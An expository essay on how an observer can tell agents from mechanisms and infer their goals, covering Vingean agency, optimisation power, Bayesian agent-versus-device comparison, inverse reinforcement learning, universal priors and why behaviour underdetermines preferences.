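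Abram Demski's *Vingean Agency* (2022) names the property after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. According to the reference article *Vingean uncertainty*, Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and an editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. In Demski's account, Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He can't predict her actions, so he can narrow his expectations only by asking which outcomes would serve her goals. He hardly needs to attribute beliefs to her. If she wants cheese and turns left, he concludes that there is probably cheese on the left, because he has no reason to think she is mistaken.

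### Three observers at ten forks

Suppose a robot enters a maze in which it has to turn left or right at each of ten forks. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible routes, and only one leads to the exit. The robot takes it. Three people have made forecasts:

- A visitor has no map but knows that the robot usually gets out. The visitor gives it a 0.9 probability of reaching the exit and has no idea which way it will turn.
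- A navigator has a map and knows that the robot wants to get out. At each fork, the navigator gives the correct turn a probability of 0.95.
- An engineer has the map and the robot's program, and runs the program to find out what the robot will do.

We can compare the visitor and the navigator with someone who expects the robot to flip a coin at every fork. Each one's gain is the reduction in log loss relative to that person, in bits. The visitor gains log₂(0.9 × 1,024) ≈ 9.8 bits on the outcome, and the navigator gains 10 × log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 9.3 bits on the moves.

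| Observer | Gain on the moves | Further gain on the outcome, once the moves are known | Part of the gain that depends on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | 0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Navigator | 9.3 | 0 | 9.3 |
| Engineer | 10 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are for a successful run. If the robot had got lost, the visitor would have done 3.3 bits worse than the person who expected coin flips.

The navigator gains slightly less than the visitor only because the navigator is less confident. Ten correct turns at 0.95 each have a joint probability of about 0.60. At 0.99 each, the probability of reaching the exit would be about 0.9, and the navigator's gain would be close to the visitor's. The map therefore lets the observer use the goal to predict the moves as well as the outcome, but it doesn't make the goal more informative overall.

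Neither the visitor nor the navigator can simulate the robot's mechanism, so both find its goal useful for prediction. The visitor also can't plan a route, so knowing the goal lets them predict the robot's destination but not its path. Vingean agency requires both of these limits on the observer. If the visitor finds a map, the robot is no longer a Vingean agent relative to them, though its goal is as useful for prediction as before. Dennett's intentional stance also covers the navigator, so it applies to more cases.

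The engineer also needs the map, because with only the program and the robot's sensor readings, they could list every turn but would not know where the turns led. Researchers are often in this position. A weak player who runs the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues gets its exact next move but may still not know who is winning. Knowing that the network plays to win, and plays well, still helps that player predict the result.

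### Optimisation power in bits

The visitor's gain is closely related to a measure that Yudkowsky proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes, and a baseline, which says how probable each outcome would be if nothing were steering toward the goal. The optimisation power of a result *x* is

−log₂ (baseline probability of an outcome ranked at least as high as *x*).

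In the maze, only one of 1,024 equally likely routes reaches the exit, so reaching it takes 10 bits. The visitor gains 0.15 bits less than that because they were only 90% sure of this outcome.

The measure depends on the size of the target, and that isn't always a good guide to difficulty. A reader of the essay compared two tasks that each require ten million binary digits. In the first, every digit must match its neighbours. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can produce either. In the second, the digits must form an audio file of a pleasant song. Many more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but the task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people see a short rule that solves it. A searcher who could only try random strings and learn whether they passed would find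 the first task harder than the second.

He allows for this in his account of why machines often fail to impress people. People use whatever they could do without effort as the starting point, rather than random noise, and count only improvements on that, so a program can look stupid even after solving a problem that no chimpanzee could solve. The number of bits therefore depends on the baseline, and a human observer's baseline depends partly on the observer's own abilities.

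A high score is also weaker evidence of an agent than it looks. Another reader pointed out that if every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that no optimiser is present, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. To judge the evidence, the observer must compare how likely the result is if an optimiser is present with how likely it is if none is.

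Demski later raised a more basic problem in *Meaning and Agency* (2023). To calculate how likely the car was to reach the airport without a competent driver, Yudkowsky has to forget that his friend is competent while keeping everything else he believes about the city. He has to know which part of the world is the agent before he can remove it, so he can't use the measure to find agents. A commenter replied that people do this naturally, for example when they judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would have done. Demski agreed, but doubted that anyone could formalize it satisfactorily without some other way of detecting agents.

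He proposes a test that uses the observer's actual beliefs. Alice *endorses* Bob as pursuing a goal if, given that goal herself and told what Bob chose, she would make the same choice. The visitor to the maze endorses the robot, because a visitor who wanted to get out and was told that the robot went left would go left too. The navigator wouldn't always follow the robot, because the map would show when it had taken a wrong turn. Endorsement therefore applies only to systems whose choices the observer can't improve on, which excludes many things people ordinarily call agents.

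### What happens when the observer improves

Demski accepts that Alice's Vingean agency vanishes if Bob becomes smarter than she is. He describes a spectrum from an Alice who knows everything Bob knows to one so simple that Bob can predict her completely. In between, each knows things the other doesn't, and Bob needs to keep track of what Alice believes, because she may be wrong.

One reader didn't see why this was a problem. Someone who tracked every molecule could predict that a helium balloon will rise without using the idea of density, but that doesn't count against the idea. Any simplified description becomes unnecessary to an observer who can calculate all the underlying details. Dennett's Martians can do this for humans, so they don't need the idea of belief to predict what people will do.

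Demski worries that the theory of agency may leave out something important. The standard theorems that derive probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices assume that the theorist knows what the agent would choose in every situation, including many that will never arise. Vingean agency cannot exist relative to an observer who knows this much. Demski compares building a theory of agency on these theorems to studying entropy without any notion of uncertainty.

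He also suggests keeping the concept by calling something an agent if it has Vingean agency from *some* perspective. He knows how ants find the food in his house, so they have very little Vingean agency for him. But he can easily take the view of someone who doesn't know, and usually does, because it saves effort to assume that ants simply find food. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy commented that her own definition of agency has a similar feature, since the same system can look like an agent when computing power is scarce but not when it is plentiful.

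The same approach answers an objection from a commenter on *Meaning and Agency*, who considers children clear examples of agents even though adults do almost everything better. Demski replied that children surprise him often enough to count as agents, and that in other cases one can look for agency by considering observers with less and less time, memory and data. Another reader noted that the level of description also matters. An adult can pick up a toy more reliably than a toddler can, but probably couldn't do it by choosing the force in each of the toddler's muscles.

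However, "from some perspective" may count too many things as agents. A person who has never studied motion can predict that a thrown stone will land on the ground, but not its path. If that is enough for agency, the stone is an agent too. The proposal needs some restriction on which perspectives count, and *Vingean Agency* doesn't supply one.

All three observers in the maze can agree that the robot is a Vingean agent for the visitor but not for the navigator or the engineer, much as people in different cities can agree that a mountain is near one of them and far from another. They would disagree only if one of them called the robot an agent without saying for which observer.

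### Plans and goals the observer can't follow

An observer can recognise an agent without understanding its plans if there is some other reason to expect it to succeed. For Kasparov, the reason is his record. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat him, could also rely on its design. *Vingean uncertainty* points out that they knew it would choose whichever move it rated most likely to win, but couldn't foresee which move that would be. They had to give up predicting its exact moves in order to build it, because anyone who could predict them could play as well as it did. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same reasoning to an AI system that designs its own successor. The system has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

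An agent is harder to recognise when the observer hasn't already thought of its goal. According to Yudkowsky, the observer uses some of the evidence to work out what the system wants and how capable it is, and the resulting hypothesis must then predict enough of the remaining evidence to make up for what was used. Suppose that each of the 1,024 routes in the maze ends in a different place, and that nothing marks the exit as special. Specifying one of these places as the goal takes 10 bits. After a single run, the hypothesis that the robot was trying to reach the place where it ended up has saved only 9.8 bits, 0.2 fewer than it took to specify the goal. If the robot starts the next day from a new entrance, again with only one route in 1,024 leading to the same place, and gets there, the observer saves another 9.8 bits, for a net saving of 9.6 bits over the two runs.

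The new entrance matters because, if the robot had started from the same place both times, "it always makes these ten turns" would explain its behaviour equally well. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a coin that always lands heads, which we can explain without a goal, just as we can the lectern. In his view, goals explain more than mechanisms when we can still predict where a system will end up after disturbing it so much that we lose track of its intermediate steps.

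An observer can sometimes recognise a system's methods without knowing its goal. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of people finding a huge alien machine. They might recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electrical power and conclude that somebody designed the machine, without any idea what the power was for. This inference works only if the aliens use methods that people understand. A system with an unfamiliar goal and unfamiliar methods might look like noise, so an observer who finds no agent can't conclude that there isn't one.

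### Gas, pinballs and thermostats

If an agent is anything whose outcome is easier to predict than its steps, a gas and a pinball both seem to qualify. We can't follow the individual molecules of a gas released into a room, but we know the gas will fill it. A pinball takes an unpredictable path but still ends up in the hole at the bottom. Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* raised the pinball example, and one asked whether it meant that gravity was highly intelligent.

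Comparing the outcome with chance gives the gas almost no optimisation power for spreading out evenly. Suppose a room contains 100 molecules, each equally likely to be in either half. About 96% of the time, each half will contain between 40 and 60 of them, so a result in that range scores only about 0.05 bits. A real gas, which has far more molecules, scores even closer to zero. If all 100 molecules gathered in the left half, that would score 100 bits.

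This doesn't deal with the pinball example, because a ball placed at random on the table would rarely land in the hole. A reader gave a better reply, pointing out that anyone who knows the probabilities for each bounce can prove that the ball will reach the bottom. Someone who knows the probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves can't prove that he will win without also knowing that he is trying to.

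Yudkowsky's randomised chess player turns this reply into a test. The observer considers a copy of the system that draws every step at random from the observer's own forecasts, and asks whether it would achieve the same result. A copy of the pinball would still fall into the hole, and a copy of the gas would still fill the room. A copy of the robot based on the visitor's forecasts would flip a coin at every fork and reach the exit once in 1,024 runs, while the visitor expects the real robot to get there nine times in ten. This gap shows that the visitor expects the robot's turns to fit the maze in a way the visitor can't work out.

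The thermostat passes this test for some observers. Another reader of *Belief in Intelligence* said that he could predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat indefinitely, but not when the heating would come on, because that depends on the weather and the number of people inside. A copy that switched the heating on at random, for the right proportion of the time, would leave the room too cold on some nights and too warm on others. The thermostat is therefore a Vingean agent only for someone who can't see the thermometer. The reader didn't find this mysterious, since all control systems behave this way.

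The test also includes things that most people would exclude. A clockwork toy that makes ten fixed turns would pass if the visitor knew its maker had matched the turns to the maze. As with the clockwork mouse, someone would have to move the goal to tell the toy from the robot.

Another difficulty is that someone could say a rock that does nothing wants to do whatever it does. *Optimization at a Distance* (johnswentworth, 2022) excludes this case by counting only effects on things far from the system in space or time, such as a party that someone is planning for next week. A rock that exactly blocks a pipe might still qualify, since it affects the water a long way downstream. In reply to a comment, johnswentworth adds that the effect must survive changes in the surroundings. The rock fails this condition because it would no longer stop the water if someone widened the pipe.

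## Comparing agent and device explanations by Bayes' rule

To exclude things like Dennett's lectern, an observer has to compare explanations that mention a goal with explanations that don't. Orseau and colleagues do this with an artificial observer. It scores goals and mechanical rules by how well they predict the same record of behaviour, then uses Bayes' rule to turn the scores into a probability that the system is an agent.

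### Two weighted averages

The observer notes the system's input and output at each step. The full record of inputs is *x*, and the full record of outputs is *y*. The boundary between the system and its surroundings is part of the frame, and the observer takes it as given before the calculation starts.

A device model *d* is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next output, considering everything so far. The observer has many such rules and gives each one a weight *w*, with weights that add up to 1. Together they give the record the probability

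M_device(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*(*d*) · *d*(*y* | *x*).

An agent model starts from a utility function *u*. The observer works out which actions would be best for *u* at each step. It assumes that the system takes one of them with probability 1 − ε and does something else with probability ε. Since the observer doesn't know the error rate ε, it averages over every value from 0 to 1, which gives a single prediction π(*u*) for each goal. Averaging over the goals gives

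M_agent(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*(*u*) · π(*u*)(*y* | *x*).

The observer starts with even odds between the two kinds of explanation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then

M_agent ÷ (M_agent + M_device).

With log loss measured in nats, the odds in favour of "agent" are *e* raised to the power (device loss − agent loss). If the agent loss is 2.3 nats lower than the device loss, the odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of "agent".

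Not knowing the right goal or rule beforehand adds only a little to the observer's log loss. Averaging over four equally weighted goals adds at most ln 4 ≈ 1.4 nats to the loss of the best of the four. Not knowing the error rate adds ln(*T* + 1) nats over *T* faultless steps with one best action at each, or about 3.0 nats for 20 steps. Guessing blindly among four possible moves would give a total loss of 27.7 nats over the same 20 steps.

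### Working backwards from actions to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from behaviour, whereas ordinary planning finds the best actions for a known goal. In standard reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They suggest using it to learn skills from an expert and to find out what a natural system is optimising. The observer needs records of what the system did and sensed, and a model of its environment.

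A record of behaviour usually fits more than one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), give the example of a system that keeps choosing an action which leads to one of three states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The system might value any of the three. They therefore compute a probability for every candidate reward function. The observer starts with a prior, for instance that most states carry almost no reward, and updates it on the assumption that the system takes action *a* with probability proportional to *e*^(α*Q*). Here *Q* is the total future reward the system can expect if it takes action *a* now and acts as well as possible afterwards, and α is the observer's confidence in the system's competence. For the icy mouse, *Q* is 0.70 for going right and 0.30 for going left, so the predicted probability of going right is 0.60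 if α is 1 and 0.98 if α is 10.

Under this rule, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Orseau and colleagues use a cruder rule that treats all mistakes alike, so overlooking a slightly better move counts against a chess player as much as giving away a queen. They chose it partly because it makes the average over error rates easy to calculate.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies the Bayesian version of the method to language models. A wide spread of probability over reward functions shows that many of them fit the model's behaviour. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write candidate reward functions as code, which a person can read and check. These methods look for the reward function that best explains the behaviour, but they don't test whether an explanation without any reward function would do better. Orseau and colleagues add that alternative,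 while MacDermott and colleagues measure how far a system's behaviour fits a goal.

### Five paths on a grid

To test the idea, Orseau and colleagues built a small grid of squares with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A triangle moves up, down, left or right. The experimenter can make it follow any sequence of moves, so there is no hidden mechanism to check its classification as an agent or a device against.

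The agent side has four goals, one for each balloon, and the observer uses the map to work out the best moves toward each goal from every square. The device side reacts only to the kind of cell directly ahead and the direction of the last move. Six kinds of cell and four directions give 24 situations, which allow 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules.

The device model learns each situation separately. When the triangle first meets a situation, the model gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle then turns left, "left" gets 2/5 the next time, then 3/6, then 4/7. Six identical responses cost ln 84 ≈ 4.4 nats in all, compared with 8.3 for blind guessing. The model is therefore good at predicting anything that repeats itself. These are the results for five paths, with the odds worked out from the losses:

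| Path | Loss as a device | Loss as an agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | over 250 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
| To the blue balloon by a poor route | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | over 30 million to 1 for device |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for device |

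The odds for the wall-following path are a lower bound because the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. The losses differ by 25.5 nats, but the reported posterior implies a difference of 17.2.

The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. This poor route is still much stronger evidence of agency than the straight one, because the balloon is hard to reach and a long record has many steps on which a mediocre goal hypothesis can predict better than a mediocre device hypothesis. The posterior therefore measures how confident the observer should be that the system is an agent, not how well or how single-mindedly it pursues its goal.

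The result for random moves needs similar care. Giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would have produced a log loss of 138.6 nats over 100 steps, lower than that of either explanation. The observer is 92% sure that the triangle is a device only because fitting patterns that weren't there increased the device model's loss slightly less than the agent model's.

### The path that changes its goal

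The most revealing path seems to head for the magenta balloon, but turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. An observer that assumes an agent keeps the same goal throughout must treat a long stretch of this path as mistakes, whichever balloon the observer picks as the goal.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, had considered this kind of behaviour in people. They describe a woman walking down a street who suddenly turns and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand an onlooker didn't know about, such as posting a letter. They showed people animations of figures moving through simple mazes, and compared the viewers' judgements about the figures' goals with the predictions of several models, including one in which goals could change. They concluded that people are flexible about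 the kind of goal they attribute.

Orseau and colleagues therefore added a version of the agent model that allows switching. At step *t*, it gives a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) to the system's dropping its current goal. Switching isn't free: with four goals, a switch at step 30 costs about ln 31 + ln 4 ≈ 4.8 nats. The same path now has three scores:

| Explanation | Loss |
|---|---|
| Agent that keeps one goal | 92.1 |
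| Device | 64.5 |
| Agent that may switch goals | 30.3 |

An observer who compares the device with the single-goal agent should conclude, at odds of about a trillion to one, that the triangle is a device. An observer who allows the agent to switch goals should conclude, at odds of about 700 trillion to one, that it is an agent. Both observers saw every move, had the same map and began with even odds. They disagree because they make different assumptions about how an agent can behave.

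The two observers may disagree only because one of them knows more, so this doesn't yet show that the truth about the path is relative. All three losses are on the same scale, and 30.3 is the lowest. An observer who had never thought of switching therefore has good reason to adopt the switching model after learning of it.

However, the result could change if other models were compared. A device model that remembered the last ten moves instead of one might beat 30.3, and a model of agents with subgoals might beat that. The switching model also has to keep switches fairly rare, because if goals could change at every step without penalty, explanations like "it wanted to go left, then it wanted to go up" would fit any path. Baker and colleagues treat a simple rule based on the direction of movement as the limiting case of their changing-goals model, so an agent that changes goals often enough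 is hard to distinguish from something that merely moves.

### What the observer has to supply

The starting odds are the observer's most obvious contribution, but probably the least important. Suppose an observer thinks devices are a thousand times more common than agents. After watching the triangle go straight to the magenta balloon, the observer would still slightly favour "device", because the evidence favours an agent by only 940 to 1. The same observer would be quite certain that the goal-switching path came from an agent. Starting odds multiply the result by a fixed amount, so a long enough record usually outweighs them.

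The classes of models matter more because a longer record cannot correct them. If neither class contains the right explanation, the observer will grow increasingly confident in the less bad of two wrong ones. For example, Orseau and colleagues admit the temptation to say that the triangle on the wall-following path "wants to avoid walls", but argue that it fades once one sees how simple the reactive rule is. This may be true, but the experiment doesn't test it. The device explanation came out ahead, but the four goals considered for the agent explanation didn't include the best candidate, avoiding walls.

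Adding goals also creates a problem. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) asks how anyone can distinguish a system directed at one goal from a system directed at a more specific version of it. A triangle that goes straight to the magenta balloon may have the goal of reaching the balloon, or of reaching it without touching a wall. If the path touches no wall, it may fit both goals equally well, and then the result depends on the weights the observer gave the two goals beforehand.

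Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, model both the agent and the device differently. They calculate the probability of getting a policy by drawing a reward function at random and taking a near-optimal policy for it, then divide this by the probability of getting the same policy by drawing one at random. Their baseline makes running in circles no more probable than any other deterministic policy, whereas the device model of Orseau and colleagues makes it much easier to predict than most. The two methods could therefore give different results for the same circling triangle, even with identical assumptions about every possible goal.

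The observer also supplies the environment. The observer calculates the "best moves" from the map and assumes that the triangle knows the map, so the 30 extra steps on the way to the blue balloon count as mistakes. They might have been sensible for an agent that had never seen the maze and had to explore it. The formalism can handle this by averaging over environments the agent might believe it is in, but the experiments assume a known one. If the observer may choose the agent's beliefs as well as its goal, many more rival interpretations become possible. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, point out that Orseau and colleagues begin with well-defined classes of agents and non-agents, and doubt that behaviour can separate the two in principle.

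Finally, the observer needs enough computing power to plan, because the method scores a goal only by the actions that would best achieve it. Without a map, the visitor to the maze could not work out those actions, so they could not have used the method. An observer therefore cannot use it to detect an agent that is Vingean relative to them. Planning takes little computation on a small grid, but finding the best move in every chess position would mean solving the game, so an observer would have to rely on a chess engine's evaluations instead.

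### If the observer considers every program

An observer might hope to escape these choices by considering every rule that a computer could follow. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to do this in the 1960s. Imagine a universal computer, one that can simulate any other, and feed it a program made of random coin flips. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, give the resulting probability of a string *x* as

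M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*),

where the sum includes every program *p* whose output begins with *x*. A program one bit longer gets half the weight. An observer who uses this prior never loses more than *n* bits compared with the best program of *n* bits, however long the record is. If any computable device describes the system, the observer will soon predict nearly as well as someone who knew that device from the start.

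No computer can calculate this prior exactly. It also depends on which universal computer the observer imagines, since a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. The invariance theorem limits this dependence, because any universal computer can run the programs of any other using a translator of fixed length. *Realism about the external world* (2026) states that the priors of two universal computers therefore never differ by more than a constant factor, whatever the string.

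A constant factor is harmless for long-run prediction, but it can change whether something counts as an agent. The evidence that the triangle was heading for the magenta balloon is 6.85 nats, or 9.9 bits, so a translator longer than 9.9 bits would be enough to reverse that conclusion.

Considering every program also weakens the contrast between agents and devices. Suppose that one program, *c* bits long, can read any goal and plan for it. Orseau and colleagues call this an interpreter for agents. The list of all devices must include "run the interpreter on this goal", which costs at most *c* bits more than stating the goal. The devices as a whole can then never do much worse than the agents, because

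M_device ≥ 2^(−*c*) · M_agent.

The odds in favour of "agent" therefore never exceed 2^*c* to 1, even if the observer watches a flawless planner for years. This limit may be very high in an ordinary programming language, but if the observer's language had a built-in three-bit command for planning, the odds could never exceed 8 to 1. The more easily an observer can describe planners as mechanisms, the less reason it has to treat "agent" as a separate category.

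Orseau and colleagues suggest charging for computing time as well as length. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced this idea in 2002 under the name "speed prior". In the variant that Filan and colleagues studied, a program that takes *t* steps gets the weight

2^(−length of *p*) ÷ *t*,

so each doubling of the running time costs as much as one more bit of program. An interpreter that needs a billion steps to plan the recorded actions pays about 30 bits for them. The agent description pays nothing, because the observer gets the planning free of charge. The upper limit on the odds now rises with the amount of planning that the behaviour would require, which seems right. A system that does what only long calculation could have recommended is a better candidate for agency than one whose behaviour a quick rule reproduces.

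This can favor agent explanations too much. A utility function can reward a system for doing exactly what some device would do, and if it avoids the time penalty applied to the device, everything begins to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues propose to compensate by counting each bit of a goal's description twice. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's original prior also counts each bit of a program twice, up to a constant factor. With that prior, the correction treats goals and devices alike except for time, while with the newer variant it puts an extra penalty on goals. The observer has to choose between the two versions, which will classify some systems differently.

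The speed priors are computable, but Filan and colleagues prove that neither version can be computed in polynomial time, so in practice they can't be used on long records. The grid experiments used neither.

Extending the universal approach to the agent side makes the choice of computer matter even more. AIXI is a theoretical agent that plans for the highest expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Orseau and colleagues say that a fully general version of their method would amount to running AIXI backwards. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that no invariance theorem protects AIXI's behaviour. For any computable policy, there is a universal prior that gives great weight to a world which behaves normally while AIXI follows the policy but never rewards it again once it departs from it. Under that prior,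 AIXI will follow the policy unless it already expects very little reward. It will never discover that it is wrong about the world, because it would have to depart from the policy to find out. An observer who can choose which prior to attribute to a system can therefore present almost any behaviour as the rational pursuit of reward.

Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that requiring a natural universal computer, for example one that is easy to simulate on some reference machine, only moves the choice to the reference machine.

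### The stone, the thermostat and the game network

Orseau and colleagues also discuss three of Dennett's examples, without calculating any odds. One is a stone, which counts as a device because physics predicts its fall better than a goal does.

They place the thermostat "on the knife edge" between the two categories, and a small calculation shows how much the result can depend on the observer's models. Suppose a thermostat gets 100 readings below its setting and 100 above it, and always switches the heating on or off correctly. One observer's device model learns a separate error rate for each kind of reading, as in the grid experiments. Its agent model has a single goal, to keep the temperature near the setting. This observer gets odds of 101² ÷ 201, or about 51 to 1, in favour of "agent", and the odds keep rising with more readings. A second observer considers the four possible deterministic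 rules and assumes a single error rate for whichever one the thermostat follows. Its odds for "agent" are only 2 to 1, and they stay there however many readings it sees. Nothing about the thermostat accounts for the difference, and more evidence would widen it. This is closer to real relativity than the goal-switching path, since both device models describe the thermostat correctly and neither observer has overlooked a goal.

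Their example of a game-playing computer is the network in AlphaGo that proposes moves. It plays Go at a high level even without the program's search. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. By the same reasoning, the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues is an agent, because listing all its parameters would take far more space than stating the rules of chess and the aim of winning.

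This comparison is a little unfair to the device explanation, because the full list of weights predicts every move exactly, while the goal predicts only that the moves will tend to be good. "It wants to win" should be compared with the shortest mechanical rule that predicts about equally well. That rule may be an ordinary chess program with a search routine, which is much shorter than the list of weights. Under a prior based on length alone, the agent and device explanations could then have fairly similar prior probabilities. A prior that also penalized computing time would separate them again, because the program has to search before each move.

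### Few choices and lucky accidents

Kenton and colleagues describe this approach as defining an agent by how far an objective compresses its behaviour, and they raise two objections to it. One is that a system with very few possible behaviours leaves nothing to compress. If a system makes a single choice between two options, the description of its policy is already too short for a goal to shorten.

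The icy mouse is an example of this. It can't see the cheese, so a simple device model has only one parameter, the probability that the mouse goes right. The agent model also has only one, the probability that the mouse makes the better choice, which is to go right. The two models give any record of the mouse's choices the same probability, so an observer who starts at even odds between them is still at even odds after a thousand runs to the right.

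One could reply that even odds are correct, because a clockwork mouse would leave the same record. The odds are also even only because the mouse was watched under one set of conditions. Suppose the mouse goes right ten times, the experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse, having learned this, goes left ten times. The odds in favour of "agent" rise to about 185,000 to 1. A clockwork mouse that kept going right would produce the same odds in favour of "device". The objection therefore applies more to the limited record than to the method. The new odds still depend on the observer, however, because they fall to about 6 to 1 for the adaptable mouse if the device model may use a different number after the cheese has moved.

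The other objection is that the approach uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it may count something as an agent when that behaviour is optimal by accident. Kenton and colleagues give the example of the rock that blocks the pipe, but it isn't a very good one. "It stays where it is" predicts the rock's behaviour as well as any goal does, so the device and agent explanations roughly tie, as they do for the icy mouse.

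A clockwork toy whose ten fixed turns happen to lead out of the maze is more troublesome. If the device model learns each fork separately, it gives those turns a probability of 1 in 1,024, while a model of an agent that wants to get out gives them 1 in 11. The observer will therefore wrongly favour "agent" by 93 to 1. Such accidents are rare if the observer picks toys at random, since only one in 1,024 would get out, but common if someone tries thousands of toys and presents only the ones that succeed.

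Training a neural network is a search of this kind. It keeps whatever parameters do well under the training conditions, so an observer can't infer from success under those conditions whether the network would adapt if its actions began to have different effects. Orseau and colleagues' formula can use evidence about this, but their definition doesn't require anyone to collect it. Kenton and colleagues define agency by whether a system would adapt to such changes.

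## Why behaviour alone does not fix a unique goal

Suppose an observer has watched a system long enough, and in enough conditions, to know its whole policy. The observer can predict everything the system will do but still can't deduce its goal, because many goals fit the same policy.

A utility function that gives every outcome zero is consistent with any behaviour. Every policy is optimal for it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, because nothing the system could do would score any better. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. As a rule of thumb, they suggest choosing the reward function that separates the observed policy as far as possible from worse ones.

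For the icy mouse, which goes right, the zero function gives no difference in expected reward between going right and going left. A reward of 1 for cheese gives a difference of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, but a reward of 1 for ending up on the right-hand square, with or without cheese, gives 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. Under the rule, the mouse's goal would therefore be the square rather than the cheese. The two goals lead to different behaviour when conditions change, a problem that Lazzati and Metelli's *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* addresses. If the cheese moves to the left and the mouse learns this, a mouse that wants cheese will go left, while one that wants the square will still go right.

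More observation can help if the observer knows how the system turns rewards into actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider systems that use a specified formula to choose better actions more often without ever ruling out worse ones. An observer who sees such a system act in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates for future rewards, can recover its reward function up to a constant. Observers of people and animals don't know how their subjects choose, so they have to infer that along with the reward.

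### Three explanations of one mouse

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) separate a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if the planner produces that policy when given that reward function.

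Take a mouse that sees the cheese and always goes toward it. At least three pairs are compatible with its policy:

| Planner | Reward for reaching the cheese | Reward for missing it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Hard-coded: goes toward the cheese whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

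All three pairs predict the same behaviour, including what the mouse will do if someone moves the cheese. But they have different implications for how to help the mouse. According to the first pair, a helper should bring it cheese. According to the second, a helper should take the cheese away, and according to the third, nothing a helper does matters to the mouse.

Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because a planner can ignore the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to an AI system that tries to serve a person without knowing how rational they are. They show that, whatever the system does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes the system's loss at least half the largest loss possible.

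The same problem affects the agent model of Orseau and colleagues when a system has only two options. They average over error rates from 0 to 1. A mouse that wants to avoid cheese but errs every time behaves exactly like one that wants cheese and never errs, so after 20 runs toward the cheese, the record has a probability of 1 in 21 under either goal. To conclude that the mouse wants cheese, an observer has to assume that it errs less than half the time.

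### Why simplicity does not settle it

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. A compatible pair is a recipe for the policy, since running the planner on the reward function produces it. The policy therefore can't be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
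2. Given the policy, a few more lines of code are enough to write a planner that always follows it, with a reward of zero.
3. This hard-coded pair is therefore nearly as simple as any compatible pair could be.

The same reasoning applies to a rational planner whose reward is 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little complexity. For the mouse, it only requires changing "highest" to "lowest" and 1 to −1, so a preference for simplicity barely distinguishes between liking cheese and hating it.

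The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which these changes take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that in a specially built language the intended pair could be written as "0" and be simpler than every other. The observer's choice of language therefore affects the answer, as it does with universal priors.

They also conjecture that the explanation people would consider sensible is usually more complex than the hard-coded one. They don't prove this, and it seems wrong for the mouse, whose sensible explanation is about as short as any. It is more plausible for people. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A sensible account of their preferences would have to state how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what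 is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and in the same person before and after hearing an argument. A policy doesn't contain the information needed to choose among these judgements.

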